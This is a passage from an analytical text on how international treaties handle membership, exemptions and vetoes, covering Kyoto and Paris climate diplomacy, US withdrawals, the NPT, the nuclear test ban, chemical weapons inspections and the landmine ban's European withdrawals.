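- Without Russia, which had 17.4 per cent, the total was 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5 per cent.

Without the United States, the remaining Annex I countries accounted for 63.9 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions, 8.9 points more than the Protocol needed to enter into force. Any state with a share larger than 8.9 per cent could therefore block it, and only Russia had one. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just short. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, announced in June 2002 that it would not ratify, which would have given Japan a veto too if it had not ratified the day before. By 2004 the Annex I countries that had ratified accounted for 44.2 per cent, and the Protocol could enter into force only if Russia joined them.

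Kyoto let countries count some of the carbon that their managed forests absorbed, up to a national ceiling. Russia had already used its position to get its ceiling raised, at Marrakesh in November 2001, from 17 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. The news agency IPS reported that other countries agreed because they feared that the Protocol would collapse if Russia rejected it as the United States had. UNFCCC's *Draft decision -/CP.7* applied the new ceiling to each of the five years, so Russia could count up to 80 million more tonnes of carbon in total, or about 290 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

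Russia did not need these credits to meet its target, which allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990. Its economy had collapsed after that year, and by 1999 its emissions were 38 per cent lower. It could sell its unused allowances to other Annex I countries, a trade that critics called "hot air" because the buyer paid for cuts that had happened anyway. But the United States would probably have been the largest buyer, and without it Russia could expect a lower price.

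European support for Russia's application to join the WTO mattered more to Russia. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* reports that the European Union had set six conditions in October 2003, all about opening up Russia's energy market. Russian officials meanwhile sounded hostile to Kyoto, and Vladimir Putin's economic adviser compared it to Auschwitz. Günter Verheugen, a European commissioner, told German legislators in January 2004 that Russia seemed to want a package deal. On 21 May the two sides settled most of their differences over trade, and Putin said that European concessions would "inevitably have an impact on our positive attitude to the Kyoto process". The Duma approved the Protocol in October by 334 votes to 73, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005.

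Russia gave up very little in this bargain. Its emissions in 2004 were still 30 per cent below the 1990 level, and Douma and Ratsiborinskaya expected it to meet its target easily. The European Union got its treaty seven years before Russia joined the WTO. When Russia ratified, it filed a declaration with the United Nations noting that the Protocol could not enter into force without Russia, and saying that it would decide later about any targets after 2012.

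### Canada leaves, and Japan and Russia refuse new targets

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002, with a target of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level, partly because it was producing much more oil from tar sands. A party that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next commitment period, plus a 30 per cent penalty. Canada's government said buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, and the exit took effect a year later. This was 16 days before the first commitment period ended, so Canada never faced a penalty. No other state has left the Protocol.

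Japan, Russia and New Zealand all refused second targets under the Kyoto Protocol but remained parties to it. The first targets expired in 2012, and no country could receive a new one without its written consent. In December 2010 Japan said it would not accept a second target under any circumstances, because the Protocol left out the two largest emitters and its targets covered little more than a quarter of the world's energy emissions. In 2004 Russia had already reserved the right to refuse one.

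The others agreed at Doha in December 2012 to a second period from 2013 to 2020. The European Union, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and a few more took targets, which covered only about 15 per cent of world emissions. The amendment containing these targets needed 144 ratifications and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

### What Kyoto did to emissions

Igor Shishlov and colleagues checked Kyoto's final accounts in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period had complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets at home and covered the difference with credits. Together the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit, but the researchers attributed about 2.2 billion tonnes of that to "hot air", surplus allowances that came mostly from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. The United States, which had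 no obligation under Kyoto, emitted about 5 per cent more in 2012 than in 1990.

To measure the Protocol's effect, researchers have to estimate what its parties would have emitted without it. One method is to build a "synthetic" version of each country from a mix of countries without targets, weighted to match the real country's emissions before the Protocol. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used this method in 2017 and found very little effect for the major emitters. Nada Maamoun used it in 2019 and found that emissions in countries with targets were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the Protocol. The results depend heavily on which countries go into the mix, and few countries without targets resembled Germany or Japan.

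Some of the emissions that parties cut may also have moved abroad. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions outside a treaty divided by the cut inside it. If parties cut 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 15 million as a result, leakage is 15 per cent. It happens in two main ways. A cement maker facing a carbon price may lose sales to a foreign rival or move its plant abroad. And when parties burn less oil and coal, world prices fall, which encourages other countries to burn more.

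Economic models of Kyoto mostly predicted leakage of between 5 and 20 per cent. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr looked for it in trade data from 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. Countries that accept climate targets may also differ from others in other ways, so they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept targets. States that join one multilateral treaty tend to join others, and membership of the Court should not affect how much coal a country burns. In 2012 they reported that Kyoto commitments had reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but had not reduced countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. Their second study, in 2015, found that the carbon contained in imports from countries without targets had risen by about 8 per cent.

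These results support the Senate's complaint, but they probably overstate it. The data end before the first target period began. China also joined the WTO in 2001, midway through the period they cover, so rich countries would have bought more Chinese steel and electronics with or without a climate treaty. Studies of the European Union's carbon market, which makes factories and power stations pay for their emissions, have mostly found little or no leakage. A 2019 study by Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, for example, found no sign that the market had shifted manufacturing trade. But European factories had received most of their permits free, and carbon prices were low. Modest cuts seem to cause little leakage, but deeper ones might cause more. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods.

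### How the Paris Agreement avoided a Senate vote

By the time negotiators met in Paris in December 2015, Barack Obama's administration required that China and India have targets of some kind and that the agreement not need the Senate's consent. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the Framework Convention in 1992, it had said that any later agreement on binding targets would need the Senate's consent.

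The negotiators met both requirements by letting every party choose its own target and making none of the targets binding. A party must submit a target, replace it every five years, report its emissions and take domestic measures aimed at reaching the target. A party that does all this and still misses its target has not violated the treaty.

The version of the Paris Agreement that delegates received on the last day said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting economy-wide targets for absolute emissions cuts. American lawyers thought that "shall" would create a new legal duty and force Obama to seek the Senate's consent. Kerry, by then secretary of state, told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it. The secretariat changed the word to "should" and read the change out with a list of minor technical corrections before the conference adopted the text.

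Obama then accepted the Agreement as an executive agreement. His lawyers argued that its binding parts were mainly procedural and that the Framework Convention and existing American law already covered them. Many Republicans objected that he had bypassed the Senate.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has a target | Annex I countries | Every party |
| Who decides how large it is | The parties, by negotiation | Each government for itself |
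| Is reaching it a legal duty? | Yes | No |
| If a party misses it | It must make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent. | A committee can offer advice but cannot punish. |

The weakness of this design was that a government could join without changing anything. Russia joined in 2019 and pledged to keep its emissions in 2030 at no more than 70 per cent of the 1990 level. Its emissions were already at about half that level, counting the carbon its forests absorb. China did not set a target for an absolute cut until September 2025, when it promised to reduce emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if every government met its target, and about 2.8°C under current policies. The Agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C.

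The estimates were considerably worse in 2015. Supporters of the Agreement partly credit its five-yearly targets for the improvement, but solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper over the same years, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects. Kyoto's stricter rules had not achieved much either, once Canada had shown how easily a party could escape them. Negotiators in other fields also have to choose whether to seek stricter commitments from fewer states.

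### Out, in and out again

The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016, and it entered into force on 4 November. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Under Article 28, a party can give notice only three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the exit takes effect a year after that. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden sent a letter of acceptance on his first day in office, and the country became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

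Trump ordered the second exit on 20 January 2025, and it was faster because the three-year wait had passed. The United Nations' formal notice to other governments, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2025 as the date of the withdrawal and 27 January 2026 as the date it takes effect. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other states outside the Agreement. Because Obama had joined by executive agreement, Trump could leave without consulting the Senate.

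### Leaving the Framework Convention

The United States then moved to leave the Framework Convention as well as the Paris Agreement. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of the treaties and organisations to which the country belonged, and on 7 January 2026 he directed it to leave 66 of them. The World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026) notes that the list includes both the Convention and the UN's panel of climate scientists. No state had left the Convention before, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the effective date. Until then the United States remains a party with the usual obligations.

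Under international law the notice is valid, because Article 25 of the Convention allows any party to leave on a year's notice. American law is less clear, because the Senate consented to the Convention in 1992 and the Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. When senators challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling the question. Presidents have ended treaties alone since then. The Center for Biological Diversity calls the withdrawal "lawless", but a court might well decline to rule on it.

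Lawyers also disagree about how the United States could return to the Framework Convention. A new president might again need the support of two thirds of the Senate, which the Center thinks would be nearly impossible to get. Or the president might be able to rely on the Senate's 1992 consent, which it never withdrew. No president has tried to rejoin a treaty of such importance that way. The dispute also affects Paris, because only parties to the Convention may belong to the Agreement. Biden could rejoin Paris in 30 days because the United States had never left the Convention. A president who took office in January 2029 would first have to rejoin the Convention, which takes 90 days after the paperwork is filed, even if nobody objects. Opponents could also argue that Obama's legal basis for joining Paris by executive agreement no longer existed.

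### How other governments responded

No other government has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate conference, said this on 12 November 2026 and took it as evidence that international cooperation had grown stronger (Meia Hora, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*, 2026).

Countries can stay in an agreement and still do less, though, when it lets each party decide how much to do. According to a New York Times report summarised by the Egyptian outlet El Balad, several parties had reduced their efforts. The European Union had relaxed its plan to phase out petrol cars and weakened some methane rules. New Zealand had sharply cut its methane target. Canada had abolished its carbon charge on consumer fuels and dropped a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. Britain and Japan were going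 ahead with their plans. It is hard to say how much the American exit contributed to these reductions, since Canada's fuel charge was unpopular at home and European carmakers had lobbied against the phase-out for years.

Public climate finance pledged to developing countries fell by more than 70 per cent in two years, according to Haberler's *ABD federal hükümeti COP31'e katılmıyor, finansmanda son 2 yılda %70 düşüş hesaplandı* (2026).

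The United States sent no official delegation to the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the second in a row it had missed. About 120 American governors, mayors, members of Congress and others attended, soon after the Democrats had won the congressional elections, and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, on why that promise might be hard to believe. She said Trump was elected again after Democrats had told other governments that his first term was "an aberration".

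The conference overran and became the longest in the history of the talks. Its Turkish and Australian leaders proposed an "Antalya pact", but the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the pact's text lacked clear references to cutting fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Delegates adopted several smaller decisions, such as one on support for countries struck by climate disasters, but did not settle a proposed target of 120 billion dollars for adapting to climate change. Around 80 countries separately signed up to a goal of meeting 35 per cent of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035.

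## Exemptions and vetoes in arms control treaties

States negotiating an arms control treaty care a great deal about who else will join and how inspectors will check compliance, because a government that secretly keeps a weapon its rivals have destroyed could win a war with it. The gain from cheating is smaller in a climate treaty, where a government that misses its target saves a little money. Major powers have bargained hard over both membership and inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the nuclear test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States joined the chemical weapons ban but limited inspections on its own territory. Other governments banned landmines without the United States, Russia or China.

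### The five states that may keep nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The date had already passed when the treaty opened, so every government knew which group it would belong to, and no other state could gain that status by testing a bomb. India first tested one in 1974, so it can join the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

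American and Soviet diplomats wrote most of the text. The other states obtained some promises in exchange for renouncing the bomb.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | May keep theirs, but must not give them to anyone or help other states to build them | Must not make or acquire any |
| Inspection | No duty to accept it | Must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material |
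| Civil nuclear power | Should share technology | Have a right to develop it and to receive help |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate towards it in good faith | Same duty |
| Amendments | Each can veto one | Only current members of the IAEA's board can veto one |

These terms were unequal, but most of the states that accepted them had no weapons programme to give up and worried mainly about their neighbours. West Germany and Japan also had American protection. Non-aligned countries had pressed for the promise on disarmament, which has no deadline. The treaty initially ran for only 25 years, so the non-nuclear states would have a chance to reconsider if the nuclear powers did nothing to disarm. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost most of that leverage.

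Inspection caused a separate dispute. IAEA inspectors count and measure nuclear material to detect whether a state has diverted any to weapons. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets and interrupt their work, while American competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. France, the Soviet Union and China followed in the 1980s. Under these voluntary agreements, each state lists the plants that the IAEA may visit and can remove any of them, and the IAEA inspects only a few. The five states accepted these inspections as a concession to fairness, and the inspections demanded little of them. They cannot uncover a forbidden weapons programme, because the treaty does not forbid these states to have one.

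France and China could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear-weapon states from the start but stayed out for 24 years. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party. China called the treaty a way for the two superpowers to keep their monopoly. Neither could stop the treaty from taking effect, because it needed ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. China joined in March 1992 and France in August. By then the Cold War had ended, inspectors had found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and South Africa had dismantled its six bombs and joined. Staying out had become more embarrassing, and joining required little of either state. The main change was that China's nuclear exports now had to comply with the treaty. American officials believed that China had earlier helped Pakistan to design a bomb.

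India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty counts only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These states could therefore join only if they disarmed, as South Africa did, or if the parties amended the definition, which any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states could veto.

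India obtained some of the benefits of membership without joining. Its 1974 test had used plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export rules. From 1992 its members would sell reactors and fuel to a state outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states only if that state accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear plants. In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group's 45 members made an exception for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted until the last days. India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones, to put 14 of the 22 reactors it had built or was building under IAEA inspection, and to continue its moratorium on testing.

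Supporters of the waiver said that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection and that India had never exported weapons technology. Critics said that India now had the civil nuclear trade that other states had given up the bomb to get. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the suppliers' group. But no state has left the NPT over the waiver. India is still not a full member of the group, because the group decides by consensus and China and a few others object.

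John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. American alliances and the cost of a bomb probably explain part of this, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also let states renounce the bomb knowing that most of their neighbours had done the same and that inspectors would check. The treaty has done less to reduce the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a Stockholm research institute's estimate that there were 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian. The total was about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow or from decisions each government made on its own. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals, New START, expired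 in February 2026.

The parties review the NPT about every five years and try to adopt a joint document by consensus. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, they failed for the third time running. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants under IAEA inspection. Geo News reports that the drafters had also dropped expressions of concern about North Korea and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

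Regional disputes also caused the two earlier failures. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided in 2026, called a third failure "disastrous". The legal effect is smaller than that suggests, since the treaty remains in force without a joint document and no state left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. However, the conferences are the other parties' main opportunity to press the five to disarm.

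### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every party to carry out any nuclear explosion, with no exemption for a privileged group. But under Article XIV, the treaty will enter into force only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors. They include all five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

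Britain, China and Russia insisted that the nuclear test ban take effect only after particular states had ratified it, because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel could still test. Pakistan would not join without India. American negotiators would have accepted an easier threshold but gave way. An earlier draft required ratification by the states that would host monitoring stations, so India withdrew its offer of stations to avoid being named. The negotiators then based the list on which states had nuclear reactors, which put India back on it.

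India objected to the treaty because it contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament and because one clause put pressure on India to ratify. In August 1996 India blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 the following month. Other states could then sign the treaty, but the annex gave India a veto over its entry into force.

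The test ban would have entered into force in 2001 under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which required ratification by any 65 states. By the end of 2000, 69 states had ratified the test ban, including Britain, France and Russia. The treaty would have brought inspectors and binding duties into effect, but without the United States, China or India. The negotiators had considered this outcome worse than risking no treaty at all.

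By July 2026, 179 states had ratified, including 35 of the 44. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not. The states that have ratified hold a conference every two years to encourage the others to ratify, but they cannot lower the threshold.

### How the United States, China and Russia stayed out of the test ban

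Bill Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate in 1997. Jesse Helms, who had also refused hearings on the law of the sea, would not take it up. After loud complaints from Democrats, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered at the end of September 1999 to hold a vote within two weeks. The treaty's supporters accepted, then found that they did not have enough votes. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few determined opponents refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 51 senators against and 48 in favour, short of the 67 it needed.

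Opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argued that other states could hide small tests and that American weapons might become unreliable without test explosions. Both arguments have weakened since. The United States has spent heavily on computer simulation and on laboratory experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The National Academy of Sciences reported in 2002 and 2012 that the country could maintain its weapons without explosive tests. But some officials still think a future warhead might need a test, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

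China signed on the first day and says it supports the treaty. Its government sent the text to the National People's Congress, which has never voted on it. Most foreign analysts think China is waiting for the United States. China also has a technical reason to hesitate. It has carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a permanent ban would preserve the American advantage in test data. Preserving that advantage is also one of the better arguments for American ratification.

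Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law revoking the ratification, saying that Russia should have the same status as the United States. Russia remains a signatory and said that it would keep its monitoring stations running and would not test unless the United States did. The revocation had little immediate effect because the treaty was not in force, but it added Russia to the states that must still ratify before the treaty can take effect.

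On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosive tests. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and an underwater drone, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said a few days later that the planned American tests would not involve one either. Trump, however, said that Russia and China were secretly carrying out explosive tests. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on whether Russia should prepare to test.

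In February 2026 American officials dated one alleged Chinese explosion to 22 June 2020. China denied the allegation. The treaty's organisation in Vienna said its network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. According to a French analyst quoted by Geo News, the draft document at the NPT conference in May still treated a return to testing by Russia, China and the United States as a risk.

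### What works without the treaty in force

In 1996, without waiting for ratification, the signatories set up the Vienna organisation as a commission to prepare for the treaty. It has since built about nine tenths of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. Seismometers detect shocks in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and other instruments detect very low-frequency sound in the air or traces of radioactive gas. A nuclear explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake makes rock slip along a fault, so they produce different patterns of waves. Radioactive xenon in the air can then confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

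The monitoring network already operates, even though the treaty cannot enter into force without the 44 states. It detected all six of North Korea's tests, including the first, which had the force of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. It is less reliable for much smaller explosions, especially if a state muffles them by setting them off in a large underground cavity. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to address such doubts, but only once it is in force, so the United States had no procedure for requesting one when it accused China over the 2020 event.

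The major powers have also stopped testing voluntarily. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan stopped in 1998, and North Korea is the only state known to have tested this century. The treaty did not cause the earlier moratoria, which began before it existed. It probably helped the later ones last, because a state that breaks a moratorium now offends 178 others that have ratified a ban, and the network would almost certainly detect any sizeable test. But each moratorium depends largely on the others. A president can end the American one without asking the Senate, and Russia has already said it would resume testing if the United States did.

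### American limits on chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy the ones they have. Its inspection rules are unusually strong, and some proposals for checking AI developers draw on them. Inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants. Article IX also allows any party to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

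The Chemical Weapons Convention received its 65th ratification in October 1996, so it was going to enter into force six months later whether or not the United States had joined. Parties would have to stop trading certain industrial chemicals with non-parties after three years, and American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to avoid losing those sales. If it stayed out, the United States would also have had no seat on the executive council and no inspectors on the staff. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force, and the United States became the 75th state to ratify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

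Senators worried more about foreign inspectors in American factories and cheating by other states than about giving up chemical weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, as Tucker points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush promised to renounce the use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the Convention was in force.

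The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions to its resolution consenting to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XXII forbids reservations to the Convention's articles, but in the first condition the Senate asserted a constitutional right to make them anyway. The next day Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, certified that he had told the other parties about this claim. In another condition, the senators advised American negotiators never again to agree to a treaty that prevents the Senate from adding reservations.

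Many of the 28 conditions concern money, reports to Congress or the handling of secret intelligence. One caps the annual American contribution at 25 million dollars, adjusted for inflation. Another preserves the right to use riot control agents such as tear gas in some peacekeeping operations. The U.S. Senate also declared that it would consider any agreement limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way only as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote.

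The conditions on inspections mattered most to other governments. Condition 18 prohibits sending samples abroad, and condition 28 requires a search warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry. Congress put both into the 1998 implementing law and also allowed the president to refuse inspections altogether. The table compares the Convention with the provisions in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

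| Subject | Convention | American law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a challenge inspection | The accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the inspection. | The president may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. |
| Entering private property | The state must give as much access as its constitution allows. | The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs a warrant. |
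| Samples | Inspectors may send them to approved laboratories in other countries. | No sample may leave the United States. |

If another party suspected a private plant in Texas of making nerve gas, it could demand a challenge inspection. If the owner refused entry, the American government would need a criminal search warrant, which would require showing a judge probable cause to believe that someone had broken the law. The party's suspicions might rest on secret intelligence that it would not share with an American court. Under the Convention, inspectors are supposed to be inside the perimeter within 108 hours of reaching the country, but a long argument over the evidence could delay them and give the owner time to clean up. Only laboratories in the United States could analyse any samples the inspectors took.

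These provisions conflict with the Convention to different degrees. The American negotiators foresaw the constitutional problem, and the inspection rules allow a state to take account of its constitutional limits on searches. A warrant requirement is therefore defensible, at least if judges act quickly. The law also limits how often inspectors can visit certain plants if the owner objects, but these limits largely match those already in the Convention. The ban on exporting samples is harder to defend, and the president's power to refuse an inspection directly contradicts Article IX.

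Critics feared that other governments would do the same. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* predicted that they would "surely exploit these loopholes" by refusing American challenge inspections or preventing inspectors from sending samples abroad. It is hard to say whether this has happened. No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so no government has had to refuse one. In routine industry inspections, inspectors normally analyse any samples on site with portable equipment, so the ban on sending them abroad has seldom mattered.

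The American exemptions may have made challenge inspections less credible, but other causes probably mattered more. A government that demands an inspection may reveal how it obtained its information, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Britain had strong evidence against Russia after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, yet it did not request a challenge inspection in Russia and instead asked the Convention's inspectors to take samples in England.

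The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed every stockpile they declared. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, although the final deadline was 2012. Not all declarations were honest. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, according to the Convention's investigators.

### The landmine ban and the states outside it

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them, and they can kill civilians for decades after a war. Talks on restricting them in the mid-1990s required consensus, which let reluctant military powers weaken the result. In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately. These governments met in Oslo in September 1997 and could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote.

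At the Oslo negotiations on the Mine Ban Convention, the United States asked to keep its mines in South Korea and some mixed systems in which antipersonnel mines protect antitank mines. It also wanted a right to withdraw during a war. Most of the other governments preferred a strict treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it, and Clinton did not sign. The convention forbids reservations. It needed only 40 ratifications to enter into force, and did so in March 1999. Russia, Pakistan, India, China and the United States, which have the five largest stockpiles of these mines, have not joined.

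The ban achieved a great deal among its parties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and that 32 parties have cleared all their known mined areas. It summarises *Landmine Monitor*, the annual survey by the campaign that helped bring about the treaty. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks that they should have destroyed.

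Evidence that the ban changed the conduct of non-parties is weaker. In a 2017 book, the political scientist Adam Bower argued that the ban had created expectations that even states outside the treaty had to take into account. The American record fits his argument quite well. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used antipersonnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones, gave none to other countries until 2024, and spent more than any other state on clearing mines.

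The treaty can explain only part of this restraint. Congress had banned exports of these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and American forces fought mostly where they did not need minefields to hold off an invader. Other non-parties that faced a strong neighbour did lay mines. India and Pakistan mined much of their border in 2001 and 2002. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* quotes the *Monitor*, which describes the mining of Ukraine, mostly by Russia, as the most extensive use in decades.

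Production is better evidence that the treaty also affected countries outside it. More than 50 countries had made antipersonnel mines before the treaty. Fifteen countries outside it now make them or keep the option of doing so, and Human Rights Watch lists only five that appear to be active (India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea). But most of the former producers stopped because they joined, so the decline mainly shows the treaty's effect on its parties. The loss of customers also discouraged the remaining producers from exporting.

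American restraint was also easy to reverse because it rested on presidential policy. Presidents have changed the rules on mines four times since 2014. In late 2024 Joe Biden made an exception to his own policy and sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cancelled Biden's limits and ordered a new policy that would let commanders use self-deactivating mines anywhere. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the *Monitor*'s finding that American forces may have scattered mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. The visual evidence showed antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but the system that scatters them normally scatters antipersonnel mines too.

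### Five European withdrawals

No state left the Mine Ban Convention in its first 26 years. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said they would recommend leaving because the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland soon reached the same decision. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) lists the dates of their withdrawal notices, and MAG, a mine clearance charity, lists when the withdrawals were due to take effect.

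| State | Notice | Effective date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers and has discussed exporting some to allies, while Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). If Poland carries out its plan, it will own more of these mines than any state except Russia.

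These states left because a neighbour outside the treaty was using mines on a huge scale and might attack them. They did not complain about the treaty's terms, which had not changed. A ban without the major powers carries this danger for its members, because they give up a weapon that the strongest army in the region keeps. The danger already existed when Finland and Poland joined in 2012, but it seemed remote to them then. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

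Ukraine could not leave as easily, because under Article 20 a state at war remains bound until the war ends, even if its six months' notice has run out. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied in December that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", as Abramson reports, but Ukraine has made and used antipersonnel mines, some of which it drops from drones. The wartime rule was meant to keep parties from abandoning the ban when it matters most, but it also gives a state that expects to be attacked a reason to leave while still at peace, as the five did.

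At the same meeting, the parties expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. The treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined.

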